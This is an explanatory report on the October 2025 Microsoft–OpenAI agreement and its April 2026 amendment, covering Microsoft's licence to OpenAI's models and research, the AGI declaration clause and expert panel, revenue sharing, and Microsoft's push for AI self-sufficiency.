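# The October 2025 Microsoft–OpenAI agreement and Microsoft's pursuit of AI self-sufficiency

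## How Microsoft and OpenAI were tied before October 2025

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new agreement on who may use OpenAI's technology, who may host it, who gets paid for it and who may build rival systems. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that Microsoft was pursuing "true self-sufficiency" in AI. Microsoft had already put about $13 billion into OpenAI's models, and the history of that investment explains most of what the two companies bargained over in 2025.

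### The first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI had been founded as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015, and it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 so that it could take investors' money. Greg Brockman, writing for OpenAI (2019), wrote that the lab needed capital for the large amount of computing required to build ever more powerful systems. He thought that building a product, the obvious way to raise the money, would change the lab's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through Azure, the business that rents out computers in Microsoft's data centres. Amazon had been the lab's original cloud partner, according to court documents later reported by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

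OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Brockman described as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could. Under the contract, this limit let OpenAI's board cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that AGI had arrived, which remained a risk to the partnership until October 2025.

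When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed investing in OpenAI, Bill Gates warned him, "You're going to burn this billion dollars," according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A confidential board memo that surfaced in court years later suggests that Microsoft invested because it feared falling behind Google, GeekWire reports.

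### What there was to license

A licence lets one company use something another company owns. If the licence is exclusive, the owner also promises not to license it to anyone else. According to the companies' joint text of October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032, but their exclusivity was to last only until AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft gave up the exclusivity in an April 2026 amendment, which left Microsoft as OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" (Microsoft, 2026).

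Most of an AI model's value is in its weights, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to users. A company that has a copy of the weights and the software to run them can run the model in its own data centre, even if OpenAI's servers go offline.

Most customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers, and never get the weights. A hotel chain's booking app, for example, might send a guest's question to the model over the internet and show the guest the reply. The chain pays for each request but has no copy of the model, so the app stops working if the developer withdraws it.

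Training compute is the amount of calculation used to set a model's weights. A thousand chips running for a hundred days do about as much calculation as ten thousand identical chips running for ten days. OpenAI was short of training compute in 2019, and the October 2025 agreement uses it to limit some of the models Microsoft may build.

### Sole cloud, and models in every product

Microsoft invested again in 2021 and announced a third round in January 2023, describing its size only as "multibillion" (Microsoft, 2023). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), drawing on trial evidence, puts the total at about $13 billion through early 2023. Excluding the first $1 billion, the 2021 and 2023 rounds came to roughly $12 billion. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment.

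Under the January 2023 terms, Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, would run OpenAI's research, API and products, including ChatGPT. Microsoft would put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products. GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, already used them, and the Azure OpenAI Service let outside developers build on the same models. *OpenAI's deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft also took a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from ChatGPT, and built the technology into Microsoft 365, its suite of office programs.

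The partnership terms announced in 2023 left each company free to sell the resulting technology independently. A business that wanted an OpenAI model could buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft, and Azure would handle its requests either way. The partners were therefore already competing for some of the same customers.

Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI became plain in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Microsoft had no board seat, and Nadella had said publicly that it did not want one. Yet text messages that GeekWire published from court filings in January 2026 show Altman consulting Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about candidates for a new board. When Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella replied "No" and Scott added a "strong no". GeekWire calls this something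 close to a "shadow veto", which seems fair, though Microsoft's influence rested on goodwill and money rather than any formal right over board appointments. According to GeekWire, internal emails that came up when Nadella testified in 2026 showed that he worried about depending on OpenAI.

### Suleyman's arrival

On 19 March 2024, four months after the boardroom crisis, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman. He had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and then a start-up called Inflection. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) told staff that Suleyman would head a new organisation, Microsoft AI, and report directly to him. Several of Suleyman's Inflection colleagues also joined, including Karén Simonyan, who became chief scientist. Simonyan had helped lead the work on AlphaZero, a program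 that taught itself chess and Go.

In his memo, Nadella put Suleyman in charge of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the company's other consumer AI products and research, including the teams behind the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Scott kept charge of overall AI strategy. Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership" and promised to keep building computing systems for OpenAI's models and products that used those models. The memo does not support reading the hire as the start of a plan to replace OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) explains that the contract also still restricted Microsoft's own work towards AGI. However, Microsoft now employed a group of people who knew how to train large models, and it had not hired them from OpenAI.

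### January 2025: from sole supplier to first in line

By early 2025, OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than its arrangement with Azure provided. On 21 January, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House. The same day, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal.

Under exclusivity, OpenAI had to use Azure when it needed more computing capacity, and if Azure was full, it had to wait or ask Microsoft for an exception. Under a right of first refusal, OpenAI had to offer the business to Microsoft first, but could go to another supplier, such as Oracle, if Microsoft turned it down. Microsoft could still take any contract it wanted, but it could no longer keep OpenAI waiting for machines that Microsoft had not built. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity,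 mainly for research and training.

GeekWire noted that Microsoft played down the change, and it had some reason to. The rest of the contract was to run through 2030: Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, revenue sharing in both directions, and the rule that OpenAI's API ran only on Azure. OpenAI had also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. The change affected where OpenAI could train its next model, but customers still reached its existing models through Microsoft's cloud.

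OpenAI was also becoming less dependent on Microsoft. Its revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, later wrote in a post quoted by GeekWire that the company had gone from one computing supplier to a range of them.

### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019 had an unusual cap on what investors could earn, set at up to 100 times their money. Large investors wanted ordinary shares with no ceiling, and OpenAI wanted to be able to list on a stock exchange one day. In December 2024 it announced that it would unwind the capped structure.

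OpenAI settled on becoming a public benefit corporation, as its rival Anthropic is. Such a company is for-profit but has a stated public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside profit. If they hold back a lucrative product because it would harm that purpose, shareholders have a much weaker complaint than they would at an ordinary firm. OpenAI first planned to eliminate its nonprofit, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and the compromise left the nonprofit in charge, as *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes.

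To become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI had to satisfy Microsoft as well as the attorneys general. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft approval rights over what the contract called "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that these rights covered the conversion. He also said that Microsoft had "Zero voting rights". Microsoft could therefore block the conversion but could not direct OpenAI's day-to-day operations.

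OpenAI needed the restructuring to go ahead. The Japanese investor SoftBank had promised $40 billion, and half of that depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring and lifting the cap. The deadline was the end of 2025, according to GeekWire, so Microsoft's approval became more valuable the longer the talks went on.

Microsoft was probably never likely to refuse the conversion outright. It was a large investor in OpenAI, and a failed conversion would have cost OpenAI billions in funding and presumably reduced the value of Microsoft's own stake. But Microsoft could take its time and ask for concessions, above all protection against a declaration of AGI, while OpenAI asked for more freedom to choose its suppliers and partners.

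### The September 2025 memorandum

On 11 September 2025 the two companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding. In a three-sentence statement posted by OpenAI (2025), they said they were working on a definitive agreement but gave no terms. Microsoft's shares still rose 2.4% in after-hours trading, Nolan reported.

According to later court filings, the memorandum gave the negotiators 45 days, which would have run out on 26 October. They closed the deal on 28 October. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI completed its recapitalisation the same day, converting its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, with the nonprofit foundation still in control and Microsoft holding about 27%.

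Both companies had meanwhile formed other partnerships. OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar cloud deal with Oracle. Microsoft had begun to list OpenAI as a competitor and to rely more on its own models, and it had added Anthropic's Claude models to its office software, Ticong notes. Each side had already started to use much of the freedom that the October agreement formalized.

### Where the evidence comes from

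The full October 2025 contract does not appear to be public. On the day of the agreement, the companies released a summary listing the changes in eleven bullet points. It is the best single source for the terms because both companies endorsed the wording, but it leaves out a lot. For example, the companies did not specify the limits on how much computation Microsoft may use for certain models, or name the members of the independent panel that is to verify AGI.

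Microsoft's filings with the US securities regulator give some of the financial details, because a listed company has to account for an investment of this size. Press reports supply some of what is missing, such as the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays, but they need checking against the companies' own text. For example, GeekWire, whose reporting from the court files is otherwise very useful, wrote that an independent panel now has to make any declaration of AGI. In the joint text, OpenAI makes the declaration and the panel verifies it.

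The most informative documents about the partnership came from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks, the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to bring the claims, as The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports. By then the exhibits were public, including the 36-page contract of 2019, which The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) covers. The exhibits are first-hand evidence of what the companies had agreed and what their executives were thinking. However, they are strongest on the years before October 2025, and the old contract is not a reliable guide to clauses that the new one replaced.

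More may emerge if OpenAI goes public, since companies that list in the United States normally have to file their most important contracts, often with parts blacked out. OpenAI has submitted a draft prospectus confidentially, which Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* describes as a way to start the process without immediately disclosing detailed finances. As of 1 December 2026, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

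## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, products and research

Under the terms in OpenAI and Microsoft's joint statement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft's intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, were to run through 2030, or end earlier if an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft got no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

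Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on the text, and Microsoft filed it with the US securities regulator the day after the announcement, so lawyers probably checked the wording with some care.

### Models and products, through 2032

The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products from 2030 to 2032. The licence now also covered models that OpenAI made after AGI, which removed a bigger risk for Microsoft than the 2030 expiry. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and released a much better model in 2029, it could have refused Microsoft that model under the 2019 terms, but the October 2025 terms would let Microsoft use it until the end of 2032.

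Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models come "with appropriate safety guardrails", a condition the companies did not explain. It may only require Microsoft to test a model before selling it. But it might also let OpenAI keep the weights of a dangerous model on its own servers and offer Microsoft an API, in which case Microsoft could use the model but not retrain it. The companies also did not say who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI decides alone, the rights are worth much less than they appear to be.

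### Research, through 2030 at the latest

The companies' definition of research IP includes confidential methods and any models that OpenAI intends only for internal deployment or research. For example, a lab might never sell a model that it trained to write practice problems for a smaller one.

Their definition of research IP excludes model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and anything related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Architecture is the layout of the network. Inference code runs a trained model, and fine-tuning code trains it further for a narrower job. Together with the weights, these are roughly what a company needs to operate and adapt someone else's finished model.

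The list does not include the code for the original training run or the training data. Many of a lab's confidential methods go into that run, so Microsoft cannot count on having the code or the data after 2030.

The companies gave no end date for Microsoft's rights to data-centre technology, writing only that Microsoft "retains" them. investingLive (2025), a financial news site, reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's chip and hardware research through 2030, and attributed this to Nadella. The joint text, however, excludes data-centre hardware from research IP. When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, Nadella answered "All of it" and gave no date. The 2030 date could still be right for a different reason. Microsoft said in January 2025 that the earlier contract covered infrastructure and ran through 2030, and in October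 the companies announced an extension only for models and products.

These hardware rights have some value because OpenAI is developing its own AI chips with the chipmaker Broadcom. Nadella said that Microsoft would first build what OpenAI designed for OpenAI's own use, then extend it. He added that Microsoft had given OpenAI a good deal of its own intellectual property when the two companies built supercomputers together.

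Nadella agreed with his interviewer that consumer hardware was the only thing missing from Microsoft's licence. The companies wrote that Microsoft's rights "now exclude" it, which suggests that the older contract would have covered it. If OpenAI sold a pocket device that ran one of its models, Microsoft could presumably use the model but not the device's design.

OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provided that they "meet requisite capability criteria". Microsoft had reason to care about this while its licence was exclusive, because an open release lets anyone use a model that only Microsoft had licensed. The criteria are not public. The phrase sounds like a minimum standard, but a maximum would make more commercial sense, because OpenAI could then publish a model some way behind its best one while the models that brought in Microsoft's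 customers stayed under licence.

### Five items sorted

The table applies the October 2025 terms to five things that OpenAI might own.

| Item | Category | How long Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a model on general sale | Model and product IP | Through 2032 |
| A confidential training recipe | Research IP | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that comes first |
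| A model that OpenAI uses only internally | Research IP | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that comes first |
| A consumer device | Excluded | No rights |
| A model that OpenAI releases in 2031 | Model and product IP | Through 2032, with guardrails if it comes after AGI |

A training recipe is a set of choices, such as which data to use, in what order, and how fast to adjust the weights. Some recipes would be only partly research IP. If OpenAI found a secret way to fine-tune a model for legal work, the method would be research IP, but the fine-tuning code would not, and a good engineer could work out much of the method from the code.

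The internal model is also hard to classify, because weights are on the list of things that are not research IP. The most natural reading is that the list applies to models for sale, and that an internal model is research IP as a whole, weights included. On that reading, OpenAI has some control over what Microsoft receives. After 2030, Microsoft would have no right to use a model that OpenAI had never released. If OpenAI put the same model on sale in 2031, Microsoft would presumably gain the right to use it, though the companies have not published a rule for models that move between the two categories.

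Microsoft could use the 2031 model for at most two years. Its research rights would already have ended, so it could run and adapt the model but would have no right to learn how OpenAI had made it. That would be a serious gap for a company that wanted to train its own models.

### Why 2032 was never the end date of exclusivity

Microsoft's licence ran through 2032, but it was exclusive only until AGI. If AGI came before then, Microsoft would keep the licence and lose the exclusivity. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint text includes exclusivity "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" among the terms the agreement preserved, and lists the 2032 date as a change.

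If the panel had verified AGI in June 2028, Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models for another four and a half years. But its rights to OpenAI's research would have ended, and OpenAI could have licensed the same models to Amazon the next day.

It is therefore wrong to say, as is common, that the deal gave Microsoft exclusive rights through 2032. Microsoft may have encouraged this mistake. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a statement that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license" to OpenAI's models and products. They did not repeat the AGI limit in that sentence, although they wrote that the October terms were unchanged. The statement confirms that the exclusivity was still in force that month, when Suleyman spoke of self-sufficiency.

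The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's licence to post-AGI models, so AGI could no longer end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products. Until April 2026, it could still end Microsoft's exclusivity. On the day of the April 2026 amendment, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison collected the AGI clause's successive wordings in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). He describes a clause that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, and writes that it appeared to end that day. For models and products, it had ended six months earlier, with the October agreement.

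OpenAI went on selling ChatGPT and access to its models, so Microsoft's licence was not "exclusive" in the sense lawyers often give the word, of shutting out even the owner.

### Running, adapting and selling the models

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella used Excel to explain how Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft put a model from OpenAI's GPT family into what he called the "middle tier" of Office, behind the screen that the user sees, and taught it to use Excel's own tools. If a calculation goes wrong, the model can find the faulty formula, which a simple AI add-on that saw only a picture of the spreadsheet could not do.

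Nadella named two ways Microsoft would adapt the models: fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and mid-training. In the first, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Mid-training is a longer round of training on a large body of specialised data, between the initial training and the final tuning. Microsoft planned to use mid-training where it had data that nobody else had. Some developers offer customers limited fine-tuning through an API, but mid-training normally requires access to the model's weights.

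The extent of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's own code is less certain. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Nadella, suggested that Microsoft could in theory "fork OpenAI's monorepo", meaning copy the company's entire codebase and develop it separately, or distil OpenAI's models. Nadella neither confirmed nor denied this, but said he did not want to use computing power to duplicate models that Microsoft could already use. Because the remark about the code came from Patel, it does not establish a term of the deal.

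There is better evidence on distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, recorded at Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, Nadella said the company had "all the OpenAI IP" and got some of its performance gains from a technique he called RKLD, with reinforcement learning on top. He said the initials stood for reverse knowledge distillation, though they usually stand for reverse Kullback–Leibler distillation. In this technique, the student writes its own answers, and training pushes the probability it gives to each next word towards the teacher's. A company that holds the teacher's weights can calculate all of the teacher's probabilities, whereas an API customer generally sees little more than the finished text.

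The licence therefore helps Microsoft build its own models as well as use OpenAI's. However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, the resulting models were subject to compute thresholds until OpenAI declared AGI.

Microsoft can also sell what it makes, through Azure and in its software subscriptions. On an earnings call on 29 April 2026, Microsoft told investors it now had a frontier model "royalty free". Amy Hood, the finance chief, linked this to Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI, which had ended two days earlier, and said free access to its partners' technology helped profit margins. Nadella said of the licence, "we fully plan to exploit it".

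### What happens when the licence runs out

The companies have not published what Microsoft must do on 1 January 2033. It might have to delete its copies of the weights, or it might keep the models it already had and receive no new ones. The question is harder for adapted models, because by then Microsoft may have spent years training GPT models on its own data. It may also have student models that learned from GPT models but contain none of OpenAI's weights. A contract could let Microsoft keep the student models but require it to retire the adapted GPT models, or it could treat both alike.

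Nadella's answers suggest that he expects Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models to end. In November 2025 he spoke of "seven more years" of access. Dylan Patel, the other interviewer, then asked what Microsoft would do once it no longer had the models, and Nadella accepted the premise and talked about the research team Microsoft was assembling. At the 2026 conference, when Stratechery suggested that time was running out, he agreed and put the remaining time at five years, although the end of 2032 was still more than six years away.

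Microsoft warned in its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to the securities regulator, that changes in its contracts or in its access to other companies' technology could make its AI products less competitive. Annual reports routinely list many possible risks, so this is weak evidence that Microsoft is particularly worried about 2032. It does confirm that Microsoft believes it could lose this access.

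### The change to a non-exclusive licence

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would become non-exclusive. PPC Land, a marketing news site, explained that OpenAI could now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its contract with Microsoft.

The amendment allowed OpenAI to license its latest weights to companies other than Microsoft, which Microsoft's exclusivity had prevented. Amazon, for example, could hold a copy of the weights, retrain the model on its own shopping data and build it into its own products, if the two companies agreed on a price. OpenAI also became free to sell all its products through other companies' clouds, but under that arrangement OpenAI controls the model and Amazon can only offer it to customers, with no right to change it.

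How much Microsoft lost depends partly on how long the exclusivity would have lasted, which nobody could know because AGI might have come in 2027 or not before 2032. It also depends on how far ahead OpenAI's models were. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes two colleagues at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that follows the company. Wes Miller thought the amendment partly acknowledged that neither partner was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry argued that Microsoft could now pick the best available models, while OpenAI's would have to be among the best to attract cloud providers.

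Berry's argument is right about the market, but Microsoft was already using Anthropic's models and did not need to give up exclusivity to buy from others. Losing exclusivity probably did hurt Microsoft, though only moderately. Its products can still contain OpenAI's models, but competitors' products may now contain the same models, adapted just as deeply.

The rights Microsoft kept matter more to its own plans than those it gave up. As of December 2026, it has a little over six years left to run, adapt and distil OpenAI's models, and it can do so even if other companies also have access to them.

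The companies did not mention research IP, the safety guardrails, consumer hardware or open-weight models in the April announcement. Willison takes the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" to mean that the AGI clause is gone, but in the announcement the phrase describes only OpenAI's revenue share payments. Two days after the announcement, Nadella spoke on the earnings call of having "all the IP rights" until 2032. He may have meant that the research rights now also last until then, but more likely he was speaking loosely, because the announcement gives that date only for models and products. Unless the companies publish more, it is safer to assume that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods still ends in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI.

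## How AGI would be declared and what it would end

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI declares that it has built AGI, and an independent panel of experts then checks the declaration. If the panel had confirmed a declaration before April 2026, Microsoft would have lost four benefits at once, including its access to OpenAI's research. Under the April 2026 amendment, three of the four no longer depend on the panel's decision. The research rights may still depend on it, but the companies have not said so.

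### The clause that OpenAI's board controlled

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI, as Ticong notes. Microsoft had no say in the decision.

Willison says Microsoft would have lost all its commercial rights, but GeekWire reports from the court files that it would have lost only its access to future models. GeekWire's version fits better with the "pre-AGI" limit in OpenAI's 2019 offer. If GeekWire is right, Microsoft could have kept using GPT-4, for example, but would have had no rights to the system that the board called AGI or to anything after it.

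Microsoft probably accepted the clause in 2019 because AGI seemed a long way off. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column from early 2026, calls the clause an easy concession at the time, and Microsoft's emails support this. Around the start of 2018, Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, told colleagues that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI".

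The 2019 contract, an exhibit in the Musk trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", The Verge reported. The wording is almost the same as in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

That definition is reasonable as a goal but makes a poor contractual test. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each field. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn. A system that did every desk job better than people but could not lay bricks or nurse patients might pass if the judges counted wages and fail if they counted workers. Reuters also asks whether anyone could measure such a system's performance before companies used it, and what would happen if legal or ethical worries slowed its use. An AI doctor might be better than human doctors for years before any hospital could lawfully rely on it.

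The Musk trial did not clarify these questions, because Musk's claims concerned promises OpenAI had made as a charity and the court did not need to decide what counts as AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, according to The Information, a technology news site.

### The $100 billion test

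A later agreement apparently made the definition harder to meet. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under terms the companies agreed in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim. The Information, as quoted by Willison, put that at about $100 billion, citing documents OpenAI had given investors.

The profit test seems to have been added to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a system that must both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the $100 billion. The common claim that the contract defined AGI as $100 billion in profit is therefore a little misleading.

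The word "ability" was also open to dispute. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so if it had to earn the $100 billion first, AGI was many years away. But a system might have the ability to earn that money before it had done so. OpenAI's board could have pointed to a new model and a confident sales forecast, and Microsoft would presumably have replied that a forecast was not enough.

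Still, the test gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI could hardly have cut it off while early investors had no prospect of getting their full return. In a 2023 passage that Willison also quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI ending the relationship by paying its investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity.

It is unclear what happened to the profit test in October 2025. The recapitalisation replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, whose returns have no cap, so the old formula would no longer work as written. The companies could have kept $100 billion as a fixed sum, gone back to the 2019 definition or written a new one. In a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) in February, they confirmed that the contractual definition was unchanged but did not say what it was.

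### What the panel does

Under the October joint text from OpenAI and Microsoft, the panel has nothing to verify until OpenAI declares AGI. The companies mentioned no way for Microsoft to request a ruling or for the panel to start an inquiry itself. If OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it, Microsoft's rights would apparently continue.

When the companies signed the agreement, OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI. It was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Reuters, and verification of the declaration would have ended that arrangement. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion, the share would be about $4 billion a year. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, wrote that the deal left OpenAI under "an entirely new level of pressure" to achieve AGI.

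Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* mentions earlier rumours that OpenAI planned to declare AGI prematurely, based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. It does not say who made these claims, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI intended. But they illustrate a weakness in the old clause. OpenAI's board alone decided whether AGI had been reached, so it could have declared AGI based on programming, which is only one kind of economically valuable work.

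The companies have not named the experts on the panel or explained who appoints them, how many there are, what evidence they may see or how long they may take. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could try again if the panel rejected its declaration. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that even the definition of AGI the panel would use was unclear.

A casual claim to have built AGI does not seem to count as a declaration under the agreement. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive the following February, so the remark had no visible effect on the contract. Altman also uses the term for things OpenAI has yet to deliver. In June 2026, around the time OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, he set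 the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", Fortune (2026) reported.

### Two timelines

Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI would end the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, Microsoft's rights to research IP, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would not end Microsoft's licence to models and products, its shareholding, or OpenAI's commitment to buy more Azure services.

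The table shows when each right would have ended under the terms that applied before the April 2026 amendment. In one case the panel verifies AGI in mid-2028, and in the other it does not verify AGI before 2033.

| Right | AGI verified in mid-2028 | No verification before 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity of the licence | Mid-2028 | End of 2032, when the licence itself expires |
| Azure API exclusivity | Mid-2028 | No end date published in October 2025 |
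| Research IP | Mid-2028 | End of 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Mid-2028, though payments might continue for longer | No end date published in October 2025 |
| Model and product IP | End of 2032 | End of 2032 |

AGI could plausibly be declared in 2028. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March of that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. They said they would define that goal rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, so OpenAI could reach it without declaring AGI. But a system that could run a research laboratory by itself would be an obvious candidate to put before the panel.

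Verification in mid-2028 would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods two and a half years early. Those might have been the most useful years of access for a company trying to train its own frontier models, since they would have covered how OpenAI built AGI and what it did next.

The end of the revenue share is harder to date. The companies said that it would last until verification, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". This probably means that OpenAI could spread what it owed over more years. If so, OpenAI might have stopped owing Microsoft a share of new sales in mid-2028 but still been paying off its share of sales from 2027. Reuters wrote that the payments would be something that "essentially goes away" with AGI, which is right about new revenue but may not be about money OpenAI already owed.

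It is also unclear when the revenue share and Azure's exclusivity over the API would have ended without AGI. In January 2025 Microsoft had said that both ran through 2030, but in October the companies tied both to AGI and gave no year. If the 2030 date survived in the contract, both rights would have ended then. If it did not, they could in principle have continued past 2032, and OpenAI would have had to keep paying Microsoft until it convinced the panel that it had achieved AGI.

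For some terms, it is also unclear whether OpenAI's declaration of AGI is enough or the panel must first verify it. The research rights and the revenue share were to end when the panel verified AGI. The two kinds of exclusivity were to last "until" AGI. In the table, this means verification, because otherwise OpenAI could have ended the exclusivity on its own, as before. But the compute thresholds, which limit some of the models Microsoft may build with OpenAI's technology, apply before AGI is "declared". If the companies chose that word carefully, OpenAI's declaration alone would lift the limit, even if the panel later rejected it.

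### Is a panel better than a board?

The Decoder objected that the companies had offered "no public standards, no independent oversight, and no transparency", and that those with the most at stake were making the decision. The complaint about transparency is fair, but the one about oversight depends on who chooses the experts. The Decoder understood that the companies would assemble the panel after a declaration. If so, each company would choose experts already knowing which answer it wanted. It would be safer to name a neutral body in advance to appoint them, as many arbitration clauses do. Microsoft and OpenAI may have done this, but they have not said so.

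The Decoder also found it odd that so much money depended on a term both chief executives had dismissed. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Satya Nadella had called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in February 2025. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it now viewed the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and no longer as a single sudden moment.

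A contractual date can still be useful when change is gradual. People grow up gradually, and the law still sets a birthday on which they become adults. But anyone can check a birthday. If AI gets a little better every few months, two honest experts could agree on everything a system can do and still date AGI three years apart. Under the October terms, those three years would have been worth billions of dollars.

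Other industries have faced the same problem. Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of rare disasters to outside investors. Some early bonds had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a set date.

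The drug example helps the case for a panel. Judging whether a drug is safe and effective is scientifically difficult, but anyone can check whether the regulator has approved it. An expert panel could similarly replace an endless argument about AGI with a decision that both companies have to accept. It also removes the worst feature of the old clause, since OpenAI can no longer declare AGI unilaterally, as TechRadar emphasised. But a drug regulator works under public rules and existed before any particular merger. Microsoft and OpenAI's panel has no published rules, and a company that lost could go to court over whether the experts had applied the right definition.

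On balance, the panel was a clear improvement for Microsoft and probably for the stability of the partnership, though a published definition of AGI would have made it better. Reuters thought it "almost inevitable" that the debate over AGI would become a contractual dispute, which was a reasonable fear while the revenue share depended on whether AGI had been reached.

### What the April 2026 amendment left

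On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms so that most of the money no longer depends on AGI. OpenAI's revenue share payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence and Azure's right to host the API are no longer exclusive, so AGI can no longer end either exclusivity. The licence was still exclusive until then, so the panel had presumably not verified AGI by that date.

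Foley was clearly right to conclude that the "until AGI" condition was gone from the revenue share. The Verge and Willison said the whole AGI clause was gone, but the companies did not mention the expert panel, the compute thresholds or the research rights.

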